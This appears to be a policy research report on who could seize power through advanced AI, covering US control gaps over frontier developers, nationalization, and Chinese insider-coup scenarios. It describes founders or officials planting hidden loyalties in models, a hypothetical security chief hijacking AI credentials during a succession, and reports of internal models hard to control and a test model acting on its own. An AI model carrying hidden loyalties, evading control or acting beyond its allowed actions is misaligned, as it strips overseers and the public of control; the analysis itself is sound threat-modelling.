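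Expecting a state takeover could also give a founder a reason to plant a hidden loyalty in the company's models, which Beijing would inherit along with the company. The longer officials waited, the more generations of models they would have to trace back to find it. They could reduce this risk without taking ownership by requiring tamper-proof training records, including for models used only inside the company. Such a rule would probably drive away fewer engineers than nationalization, but it would help only if officials learned to interpret the records.

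## Whether Washington takes control before or after a company gains decisive capability

The US government has fewer ways than the Chinese government to make an AI company cooperate. It may therefore gain working control of the strongest models only after a company has gained decisive capability. In that case, company leaders would have their best chance of seizing power before officials could monitor, direct and stop the systems. The executive (the president, and the officials and commanders under the president) would have its best chance afterwards.

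If officials had working control of a company before it gained decisive capability, its leaders would never get the chance to use that capability themselves, and the executive branch would hold it as soon as it existed. The argument that risk passes from company leaders to the president therefore depends on there being a period when a company has decisive capability and officials do not yet control it. Without such a period, the president is the main danger from the start.

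### An example with invented numbers

This example covers the four years after a company gains decisive capability, and all its figures are invented. Company leaders have a 2% chance per year of seizing power during a control gap and a 0.2% chance otherwise. The executive branch has a 0.5% chance per year before state control and a 1.5% chance after it.

With no gap, the four-year risk is 4 × 0.2% = 0.8% from company leaders and 4 × 1.5% = 6% from the executive. With an 18-month gap, the risk from company leaders is 2% a year for 1.5 years and 0.2% a year for 2.5 years, or 3% + 0.5% = 3.5% in total. The risk from the executive is 0.5% a year for 1.5 years and 1.5% a year for 2.5 years, or 0.75% + 3.75% = 4.5%.

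| | Company leaders | Executive | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0.8% | 6% | 6.8% |
| 18-month gap | 3.5% | 4.5% | 8% |

Closing the gap lowers the company leaders' sum by 2.7 percentage points but raises the executive's by 1.5 points. Earlier state control therefore reduces risk overall, but more than half of the risk it removes from the companies shifts to the government.

Company leaders pose four times as much risk as the executive during the 18-month gap, but the executive poses more risk over the full four years. Company leaders would pose the greater total risk only if the gap lasted longer than about 22 months.

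Small changes to the figures can reverse the case for early control. Closing the gap would not reduce the combined risk if state control raised the executive's yearly chance to 2.3% instead of 1.5%, or if company leaders had only a 1.2% yearly chance during the gap. The lower figure for company leaders is plausible because they would have no army to act through. The example also keeps every rate constant, but a robot army would make the executive more dangerous whether or not the state controlled an AI developer.

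The company figures can also be used to estimate how much a gap in control would matter in China. Officials there already have authority over every developer, so formally there is no gap, and the founders' total is 0.8% (four years at 0.2%). If officials needed a year to learn how to verify the models, the total would rise to 2.6% (one year at 2% and three at 0.2%). The true figure is probably lower, because Chinese police can detain a founder on suspicion alone. The executive's figures do not apply to China, where the danger is that the Party leadership will entrench itself, not that it will seize power.

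### Early access to new models

Officials cannot direct or stop an AI system they do not know about, so they need to learn of new models early. In 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters with the government. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Several disputes in 2026 then tested how much control Washington has.

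The replacement that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 is weaker. It asks companies to give the government access to advanced models for 30 days before release, and The Cairo Review notes that it rejects any system of licences or advance approval. A few weeks earlier, according to Lichtenberg, Trump had backed out of signing another, reportedly stronger order.

Early access became more of an expectation than the order suggests, but not a legal duty. By the middle of the year, several AI executives reportedly believed that officials expected to see advanced models early and to discuss every major launch. In September, executives signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which sets out four layers of safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate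 US AI strategy* (2026).

Even a compulsory review before release might come too late. A control gap opens when a company starts using a model internally, which may be months before it offers the model to customers. If the company never released the model, the June order would give officials no occasion to review it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it is to direct a model that someone else maintains. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides could not agree on how the military might use the company's Claude models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons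 or domestic mass surveillance.

In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. This label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

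The appeals court's majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national-security work. Anthropic wanted to limit what the government could do with its AI, but a chief executive seeking power could alter a model in the same way.

The Pentagon responded by giving up the model, which it could replace because other companies sell comparable ones. The supply chain label punishes a company but gives officials no control over what it has built. If Anthropic had already had decisive capability, the same response would have left the company with the strongest AI and the armed forces without access to it.

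The government was also divided. In June, four months after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk, reports suggested that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Officials will find it hard to agree on when to take control of a developer if some offices depend on its model while others ban it.

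### The restriction on Fable 5

Officials have been much better at stopping a release. In June, the government said it had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but gave no evidence or specifics. The Cairo Review says the warning reportedly came from Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company. The government banned foreign users, which led Anthropic to disable the model for everyone. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions.

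The restriction was temporary. In November, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, which is among the strongest models available to the public.

Fable 5 is the best evidence that Washington could act in time. Officials held back the model even though its developer considered it ready, and they did so without owning any part of the company. But the Cairo Review found that no one had clear authority over the release. Cloud providers, AI developers, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised the decision together.

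The government also seems to have depended on a private company for its information. Amazon could raise concerns about a model that many people were using, but it might not notice if a few executives misused a secret one. Banning customers from using a model does not take it away from its developer, and can even leave the company's own staff as the only people who can use it.

### Talk of public stakes in AI companies

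On June 5, Trump said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Three days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a more ambitious plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would require the largest AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund as a one-time tax. The fund would give Americans dividends, voting rights and seats on company boards.

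Neither proposal appears to have given the government a stake in a leading AI company by early December.

The size of a public stake matters less than the rights attached to it. The founders' special share in Anthropic carries 50.1% of the votes. A fund could own half of Anthropic's ordinary shares and still lose every vote to the founders, unless the law that created the fund also changed the voting rules. The public's representatives would learn more if they had seats on the board, but directors usually learn about a model from the managers they are supposed to supervise.

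A stake could even make officials less willing to intervene, because a government that owned shares in a struggling AI company would lose money by delaying the company's next model. Lichtenberg points out that OpenAI's documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, so a public investment might amount to a bailout.

### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, said oversight would develop through discussion, as it had in finance, where banks and regulators worked out risk models together. He also said the force would review existing law and consider what Congress might do.

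The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15, and the charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force also agreed at that meeting to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss any new laws or rules.

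The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate corrections. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Nothing announced so far lets the force inspect a company's internal models without permission, change them or shut them down. It would have to rely on powers its members hold in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, can investigate companies for deceiving consumers, and Michael has influence over military contracts. Officials could use these powers to hurt a company badly, but the powers were not designed to give them control of a model.

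The reporting system would help officials learn about accidents, but it could easily miss the start of a control gap. A model that automated most of a company's research without breaking any rules would be a commercial success and would not count as an incident. Within its 120 days, the force could also ask companies to report large gains in capability and unusual uses of internal models, though they would not have to answer unless Congress or an existing law required it.

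### Models that companies keep to themselves

Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Internal tests had shown that some of these were hard to contain or control. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

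Keeping a dangerous model from the public makes sense if the danger comes from customers, but it does not protect the public from the company's own leaders, and it gives them exclusive access for longer. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The president has shown little interest in compulsory oversight of these models. On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He may prefer informal pressure because it lets the White House act case by case, as it did with Fable 5, but officials can only use it on models they know about.

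None of this shows that a control gap has opened. A model can be far ahead of public ones without being able to overpower a government, and AI still cannot do the most important research on its own. Officials may also know more than they have said, since they have been working with companies on secret safety measures.

Still, if a company gained decisive capability in the next few months, it would probably do so before Washington had working control. The government has shown that it can block a release within the limits of existing law, but it has no reliable way to learn what a company is doing internally and little ability to direct that activity. How long the company then stayed outside Washington's control would depend on how soon someone raised the alarm and how much the law let officials do.

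### The legal limits on a takeover

A president who wanted to close the gap by seizing a company would need money and authority. The Fifth Amendment puts few limits on what private property the government may take, which can include land, patents or company shares, but it requires the government to pay "just compensation". Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion before its shares went on sale, more than any president could easily find without Congress.

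The main precedent on the president's authority to take over private companies is the steel seizure case of 1952. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills without authorization from Congress. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when the president acts against its will.

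No current law was written to let a president seize an AI company. If a president seized one anyway, government lawyers would probably argue that superintelligence was a graver emergency than a steel strike. They might persuade a court, especially if the company's own leaders had said its models could threaten the country.

The courts might also rule too late. Truman held the mills for about eight weeks before the Supreme Court decided the case, and the owners then got them back in much the same condition. In eight weeks, officials could copy an AI company's models and use them. A court could return the company to its owners and order officials to delete their copies, but it would struggle to confirm that they had.

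The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, though it does not allow a seizure. Biden's order shows that officials can also use the Act to demand information. It could therefore help them learn about new models and secure computing power for the state. It is much less certain that the Act could force a developer to build a model without safeguards, because the developer would have to make a new product rather than deliver an existing one sooner.

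The information powers are probably the most useful of these tools for closing a control gap. A president could invoke them without buying anything or replacing managers, and they would cover models that a company did not plan to release. Trump could in principle restore a reporting requirement like the one Biden imposed.

### Whether the government could seize Anthropic cheaply

Having to compensate shareholders may be a weaker obstacle to a government takeover than it looks. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government could control a company without buying all of it. If a company had 100 million identical shares worth $2 each, the government could take all of them for $200 million or a controlling 51% for $102 million.

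Control of Anthropic could cost even less, because the company's structure separates control from ownership. The founders have a share called Class F, and another share, Class T, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint a majority of the board. Neither carries a claim on the company's profits. Whoever held both could run Anthropic while other investors owned nearly all of its economic value.

Porcaro suggests that the government might therefore seize just these two shares. It would have to pay something, since control of Anthropic has value, but the amount might be far below $1.4 trillion. Other shareholders could have trouble claiming more because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit. Anthropic has also warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

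Other AI companies have similar weak points. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes, and a nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI appoints the company's entire board. These arrangements protect a company's leaders from its investors, but they also mean that a government seeking control has fewer people to pressure.

The argument is ingenious but untested. Porcaro expects shareholders to sue and thinks a court might be sceptical of its novelty. A court might also set a high price on the two shares, since a private buyer would pay a great deal to control Anthropic. Even if the price were low, a president acting alone would still have to overcome the precedent set by the steel seizure case.

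If officials seized the company's shares, they would gain legal control quickly and could dismiss the chief executive within days, but they might lack working control for months. They would not know how the models work, and Porcaro notes that engineers might leave, in which case the new managers would have nobody to explain the systems to them.

A cheap seizure would also remove a check on the president. Congress would almost certainly have a say in the terms if taking over a leading developer cost more than a trillion dollars, but a president might try to do it alone if it cost a small fraction of that.

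### For and against nationalization

Supporters of nationalization can quote the companies' own leaders, who have warned for years that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Supporters can argue that if decisive capability is coming, the government should take control before a few executives have to decide what to do with it.

Early action would also give legislators time to write rules and debate them in public, so officials would not have to improvise as they did over Fable 5. Sanders adds that, in fairness, the trillions of dollars AI creates should improve everyone's life, and the public should have votes and board seats as well as dividends.

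Opponents reply that the executive would be the greater danger. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave the United States with a Chinese-style social credit system.

Another objection is commercial. The Cairo Review warns that unpredictable government intervention, even short of ownership, makes American models less attractive abroad. Foreign customers who fear suddenly losing access may choose Chinese models that they can download and keep.

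Some people in the industry think the supporters are already winning the argument. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said in June that he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that the government would nationalize their companies. Karp was urging them to be more careful about how they spoke of AI and jobs, so his forecast was partly a warning.

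Both sides are partly right, as the invented figures illustrate. The case for nationalization is strong only if Congress and the courts can keep the risk from the executive low after the transfer, and they would have to set up checks to do so before the president took control of the models.

A more limited form of control might avoid much of the trade-off. Inspectors could examine a company's internal models and stop them, but nobody in the executive could direct the models. If that kept the risk from company leaders at 0.2% a year and the risk from the executive at 0.5%, the combined risk over four years would be 2.8%, compared with 6.8% under full state control from the start.

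Such an arrangement would be hard to maintain in a war or a race with China, when a president would want to use the models, not just inspect them. The inspectors would also need enough independence to refuse the president. The Super Intelligence Force could not do this job in its present form, because its leaders work for the president.

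## Whether insiders could use AI against China's leader

Early Party control of AI developers leaves a Chinese AI founder little chance of taking power, but it does not determine who inside the Party-state would gain most from AI. Xi Jinping commands the army, the police and the developers through other people, including generals, security chiefs and the officials who run the leadership's communications. Xi is China's single lead actor only if none of these people could turn the state's AI against him.

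An insider who ousted the leader might keep the Party in charge and change little that foreigners could see, but would still have seized power and taken command of whatever AI the state had built. Forethought argues that AI-enabled coups could happen in autocracies as well as democracies, though it designed its detailed safeguards for democracies.

### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik separates two problems that every dictator faces. The first, authoritarian control, is keeping down the majority who have no share in power. The second, authoritarian power-sharing, is managing the allies whose help the dictator needs, such as generals and senior party members. No independent court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and these allies, so both sides ultimately rely on the threat of violence.

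Cameras, censorship and predictive policing mostly address the problem of control. Svolik's data suggest that power-sharing is the more dangerous problem for the person at the top. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost office by nonconstitutional means, a category that leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Svolik could establish how 303 of them fell:

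| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders forced the leader out | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising succeeded | 32 | 11% |
| The leader stepped down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed the leader | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his 205 coups include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Insiders are still the most common cause of a leader's fall when leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded. But these figures are shares of the leaders who fell, not the odds that a particular leader will fall. They also mix short-lived juntas with parties that have ruled for decades, so they are a poor guide to the size of the risk in China.

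Svolik's distinction between contested and established autocrats is more useful for that. A contested autocrat's allies can still credibly threaten to rebel, which limits how much power the autocrat can take from them. Each time the autocrat takes a little more, the allies may hold back from rebelling because they are unsure of winning. After this has happened several times, they may be too weak to try. The autocrat is then established, as Stalin was after the purges of the 1930s and Mao after 1958. Inner circles rarely overthrow established autocrats. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule.

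AI could help a leader make this transition by exposing plots early and reducing the need for allies. It could also help one of those allies rebel.

### Coup-proofing before AI

Coup-proofing means arranging a state so that a small group cannot easily seize it. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. Their rulers relied on family, ethnic and religious loyalties, built armed forces parallel to the regular army, and set up several security agencies that watched one another. They also funded these measures generously, because unpaid guards are themselves a danger to the ruler.

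A parallel force might prevent a coup by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, or by giving some soldiers a reason to fight them. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) tested both explanations with data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had parallel forces, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist.

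De Bruin told Hamilton College that the method does not deter soldiers from attempting coups and can even provoke them, because regular officers resent the rival force. A failed coup is also more likely to grow into a civil war when two armed organizations already face each other. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, similarly found that coup-proofing gave rulers more time but left the underlying risk high.

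Purges are also risky, because a general who expects to be purged next has a reason to act against the ruler first. The ruler therefore has to remove the targets before they can organize.

### What AI changes for the leader and the plotters

A guard force of machines loyal only to the leader could provide the benefit of a parallel army with fewer drawbacks. The machines would need no incentive to resist a coup, and they would not resent the regular army or demand higher pay. Human officers might still resent the machines, but they would have fewer troops to act on that resentment.

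However, someone has to install these systems, update them and control the credentials used to verify orders. A leader in their seventies is unlikely to do this personally. The people who do could plant a secret loyalty, change what the leader sees or lock the leader out. Forethought notes that government officials, as well as company leaders, could plant such loyalties.

AI also changes how many people a plot needs. As an invented example, suppose a traditional coup requires 40 conspirators, each with an independent 5% chance of giving it away. The plot would stay secret about 13% of the time, compared with about 86% for a plot by three people who control the leader's systems. If AI surveillance raised each conspirator's chance of exposure to 20%, the large plot would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of staying secret, while the small one would have about a 50% chance. A coup needs more than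 secrecy, but the example shows how the same technology could nearly eliminate the danger from generals and leave a serious danger from a few administrators.

Each traditional method of coup-proofing changes in a similar way:

| Method | How AI could help the leader | What it could offer an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Rival forces | Machines resist a coup without needing a reason | One hidden flaw could disable both forces if they use the same model |
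| Overlapping agencies | AI compares their reports and finds contradictions | Whoever manages the comparison can bury a warning |
| Purges | AI finds networks of officers who owe each other favours | Whoever manages the search can fabricate evidence against rivals |
| Personal loyalty | The leader needs fewer trusted people | Each remaining person has more power |

The first row matters most, given De Bruin's findings. A rival force protects a ruler because its members decide for themselves to resist a coup. Two forces that run on the same compromised model would make the same decision, even if their commanders were formally independent.

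The leader could respond by dividing the work, so that one agency maintains the systems, another holds the credentials and a third audits both. This is Quinlivan's system of overlapping agencies again. Dividing the work would make a three-person plot much harder, but it would also slow down repairs and give three agencies some knowledge of how to get into the systems.

### The removals of Chinese commanders

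China already uses several of these methods. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party rather than the state, political commissars share authority with commanders, and discipline inspectors watch both. The paramilitary People's Armed Police is a separate force, but since 2018 it has answered only to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the army. This puts all the main armed forces under Xi but removes some of the independence that makes a rival force useful.

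The commission had seven members after the Party congress of 2022. Xi has since removed five of the other six:

| Member | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Lost the post and the seat in October 2023 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Lost the seat in June 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | The Party announced his expulsion in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | The Party announced his expulsion in September 2026 |
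| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | The Party announced his expulsion in September 2026 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Became a vice-chairman in 2025 and joined the Politburo in October 2026 |

*China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Politburo, the Party's top governing body, had no military member until Zhang Shengmin's promotion. Zhang, the only general left alongside Xi on the Central Military Commission, also helps oversee discipline in the armed forces.

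The purge extends far beyond the commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that more than 100 senior commanders have probably been purged since 2022, according to Li's (2026) *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Party. Li also reports that Zhong Shaojun, a long-time aide to Xi, lost his seat in the legislature in August 2026. That month, CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that new generals had taken over key commands but that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts.

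These removals are well documented, but the reasons for them are not. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that the two generals had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. Xinhua is a state news agency, and no independent court has tested the charges. The generals may have plotted, enriched themselves, resisted Xi's policies or become too powerful. In October, the Central Committee, the larger body that formally elects the Politburo, declared that the leadership had removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military", according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). A leader would have reason to use that wording whether he had uncovered a real conspiracy or invented one.

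In Svolik's terms, the removals suggest that Xi is now closer to an established autocrat than a contested one. Zhang Youxia was the army's most senior general and had been a close ally of Xi, yet nobody is known to have resisted the investigation into him. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) likewise describes the purges as strengthening Xi's control but raising doubts about readiness for war.

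A more worrying interpretation for Xi is that he removed so many commanders because he could not trust the army. Both interpretations could be true, since a leader can defeat every rival and still have good reason to expect more. The public charges do not mention AI, and there is no public evidence that anyone in China has tried to use it against Xi. The claim that insiders might do so is inferred from how dictators have fallen elsewhere and from what future AI systems could do.

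### No named successor

Xi is preparing for a fourth term as Party leader without an heir, according to 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). The next Party congress is due in autumn 2027, when he will be 74. By the end of a full five-year term, he would be 79 and would have been in power for twenty years.

A leader has a sound reason not to name an heir, because officials who expect the heir to take over may start obeying that person early, and the heir may grow tired of waiting. But without an heir, the leader's death or sudden illness would leave several people with a claim to the job and no agreed way to choose between them quickly. The Central Committee formally elects the general secretary, though in practice a few senior figures settle the choice beforehand. Those figures would have to agree while some of them controlled troops, police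 or information.

A leader's illness could be as dangerous as his death. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) uses the leader's health as one factor in estimating the risk of a coup. Allies support a leader partly for future rewards, which a leader who may soon die cannot credibly promise.

Control of the guards was decisive in one Chinese succession. Mao died on September 9, 1976, and less than a month later his successor, Hua Guofeng, ordered the arrest of four leading radicals, including Mao's widow. Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leadership's bodyguards, carried out the arrests. Wang did not become the leader, but Hua could hardly have made the arrests without him.

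### A security chief in a succession

Suppose a modern security chief in Wang's position also manages the leader's AI systems. The leader has a severe stroke, and only the chief and the doctors know. The chief's options then depend on the stage AI has reached.

At Stage 1, the systems summarize reports, monitor officials and draft the leader's messages. The chief could keep up the appearance of normal work for a few days, search the records for damaging material on each contender and warn a favoured one. That would be valuable, but detaining the other contenders would still require several hundred guards, some of whom might ask to see the leader or telephone a general. The chief would probably have to settle for choosing the next leader, much as Wang did.

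At Stage 2, the chief might obtain models that other officials did not know about. The chief could use them to simulate how each contender would react, imitate the leader convincingly or plant a secret loyalty in the next version of the security systems. This would require a developer's cooperation or enough AI to do without it, and the army might have different models on networks the chief could not reach. Soldiers and police would also still be human, so Stage 2 would be a better time to prepare a seizure than to carry one out.

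At Stage 3, AI directs much of the police and the guard force, and the result could depend on whether the systems obey the leader personally or the office of general secretary, a design detail that few people had thought about. If they obey the leader personally, nobody can give them valid orders once the leader is incapacitated, and whoever can reset their credentials controls them. If they obey the office, someone has to tell them who holds it, and the chief could enter false information before the Politburo had met. The chief would not need to do so if the systems already had a secret loyalty.

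The systems could then cut the contenders' communications and confine them to their homes overnight. Members of the Central Committee would hear an announcement the next morning that the matter was settled, and they would have no troops to appeal to.

The plan could fail if the army's systems are independent and follow a different leader. It could also fail if the leader has left instructions to detain anyone who touches the credentials, or if another official has already planted a hidden loyalty in the AI. The chief would also be taking an enormous risk by relying on a hidden loyalty that has never been tested in a real crisis. These obstacles are smaller if the leader has merged systems for convenience or to save money than if the leader has deliberately kept them separate.

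### Why the American calendar matters

The United States fixes in advance when power changes hands. The Constitution ends a president's term at noon on January 20 and bars anyone from winning a third presidential election. If a president dies, the vice president takes over immediately, and a law lists who comes next. Courts and Congress can settle a dispute over who won. Engineers could therefore build a military system that stopped accepting one president's orders at a known time and checked the next president's credentials with more than one institution. Chinese engineers couldn't schedule a handover this way because China sets no date for power to change hands.

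American insiders can still exploit a president's weakness. After Woodrow Wilson had a stroke in October 1919, his wife and his doctor hid its severity from the public for months and controlled who could see him. A White House aide today might hide a president's condition more convincingly by using AI that could imitate his voice and writing. But Wilson's term ended in March 1921, and the people around him lost their influence when he left office.

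A fixed date for leaving office creates a different danger, because a president who does not want to leave knows exactly when to act. The most important insiders in that case are the officials who help the president stay or refuse to. An American aide would also find it harder than a Chinese security chief to take power in their own name, since the courts, Congress and the states would not recognize the aide as president. At Stage 3, that protection would depend on whether the machines followed those institutions' decisions.

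### When insiders would have their best chance

China's generals probably have their best chance of overthrowing the leader before AI can replace their troops, and they might foresee this and act while soldiers will still follow them. Xi's purges have made a coup less likely for now by removing the commanders best placed to lead one, and Stage 1 surveillance makes it harder for their replacements to build a network. The risk of a coup could rise again if the leader began installing a machine guard force slowly enough for officers to organize against it.

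Security chiefs and technical administrators would have their best chance during a succession at Stage 3. Tampering with the systems is dangerous while a healthy leader uses them every day, because the leader may notice a refused order or a missing report. That check disappears once the leader is dead or incapacitated. For a few days, an insider might pose the greatest risk in China of taking unchecked power, even if the leader had been the greater risk for the previous twenty years.

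Insiders might also never get a realistic opportunity. A leader could hand over power while alive and supervise the transfer of every credential to the successor, or keep the army's and the police's systems separate enough that nobody could control both. If the succession came before Stage 3, the contenders would still need human guards and soldiers, and AI would probably only give some contenders better information. Xi could remain in office until 2032 or later, so the insider risk depends heavily on whether China automates its security forces before he leaves.

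## How China's technical lag and rivalry with the United States change the timing

How soon China could automate its security forces depends on how far its developers trail American ones and how quickly the state adopts the models it already has. A research lag might delay every stage, but fast adoption might bring Stage 3 forward. Each country's progress through the stages also affects the other's, because each government reacts to what it believes the other's developers are doing.

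### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. On its capability index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Recent estimates fall on both sides of that average. Tom's Hardware, relaying a Mozilla report, put the lag at four months for Chinese models that anyone can download (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) said the gap could be as much as nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

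The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found downloadable models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably measure the lag better.

Other estimates give the performance gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages can't be converted into months, and a small difference in average score can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks.

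A reasonable estimate of China's lag is four to nine months, comparing released models. The lag behind the best American systems is probably longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back much stronger models than they have released.

China is much further behind in computing power. The United States has acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips, but many are less powerful.

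These figures supersede the shares of about 75% and 15% that Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* cites for May 2025. The older shares describe clusters of AI chips, while Epoch based the new ones mainly on customs records, so the drop from 15% to 10% does not prove that China's actual share fell. Smuggling adds more uncertainty, since Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

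Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative to the American chip designer Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its biggest shortage is fast memory. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Washington could shorten the lag by allowing more chip exports to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

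### How a seven-month lag could grow

China is seven months behind the United States today, but the lag may differ at later milestones. Suppose developers in both countries advance by one unit a month and China is seven units behind. If American developers then automate much of their research and start advancing by two units a month while China's pace stays the same, the gap will widen by one unit each month.

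After a year, the Americans have advanced 24 units. If Chinese developers continue at the old pace, they need 31 months to reach the same point, 19 months more than the Americans. But if their pace also doubles once they reach the level at which the American acceleration began, they arrive only seven months later than the Americans.

The second case assumes that China has enough chips to run automated researchers, which is doubtful given its small share of computing power. Theft, distillation and methods published by American developers could make up for some of the shortage, but China's Stage 2 might still begin well over a year after America's, even if its released models look only a few months behind.

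### Whether the lag delays every Chinese actor

China's technical lag may postpone the peak risk from every actor there, but the case is strongest for founders, who would need automated research to plant a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing. The lag could also make founders weaker. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and a founder short of money and chips has more reason to stay on good terms with officials.

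The inference is weaker for the Party leadership, which can police its citizens without the world's best model if it has enough chips to run adequate models widely.

China is already adding chips of this kind. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei processors at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run models, not train them. The chips would serve DeepSeek's users, and nothing suggests they are meant for the police. But the plan shows that Chinese chips can support wide use of AI even though they are poorly suited to catching up in research.

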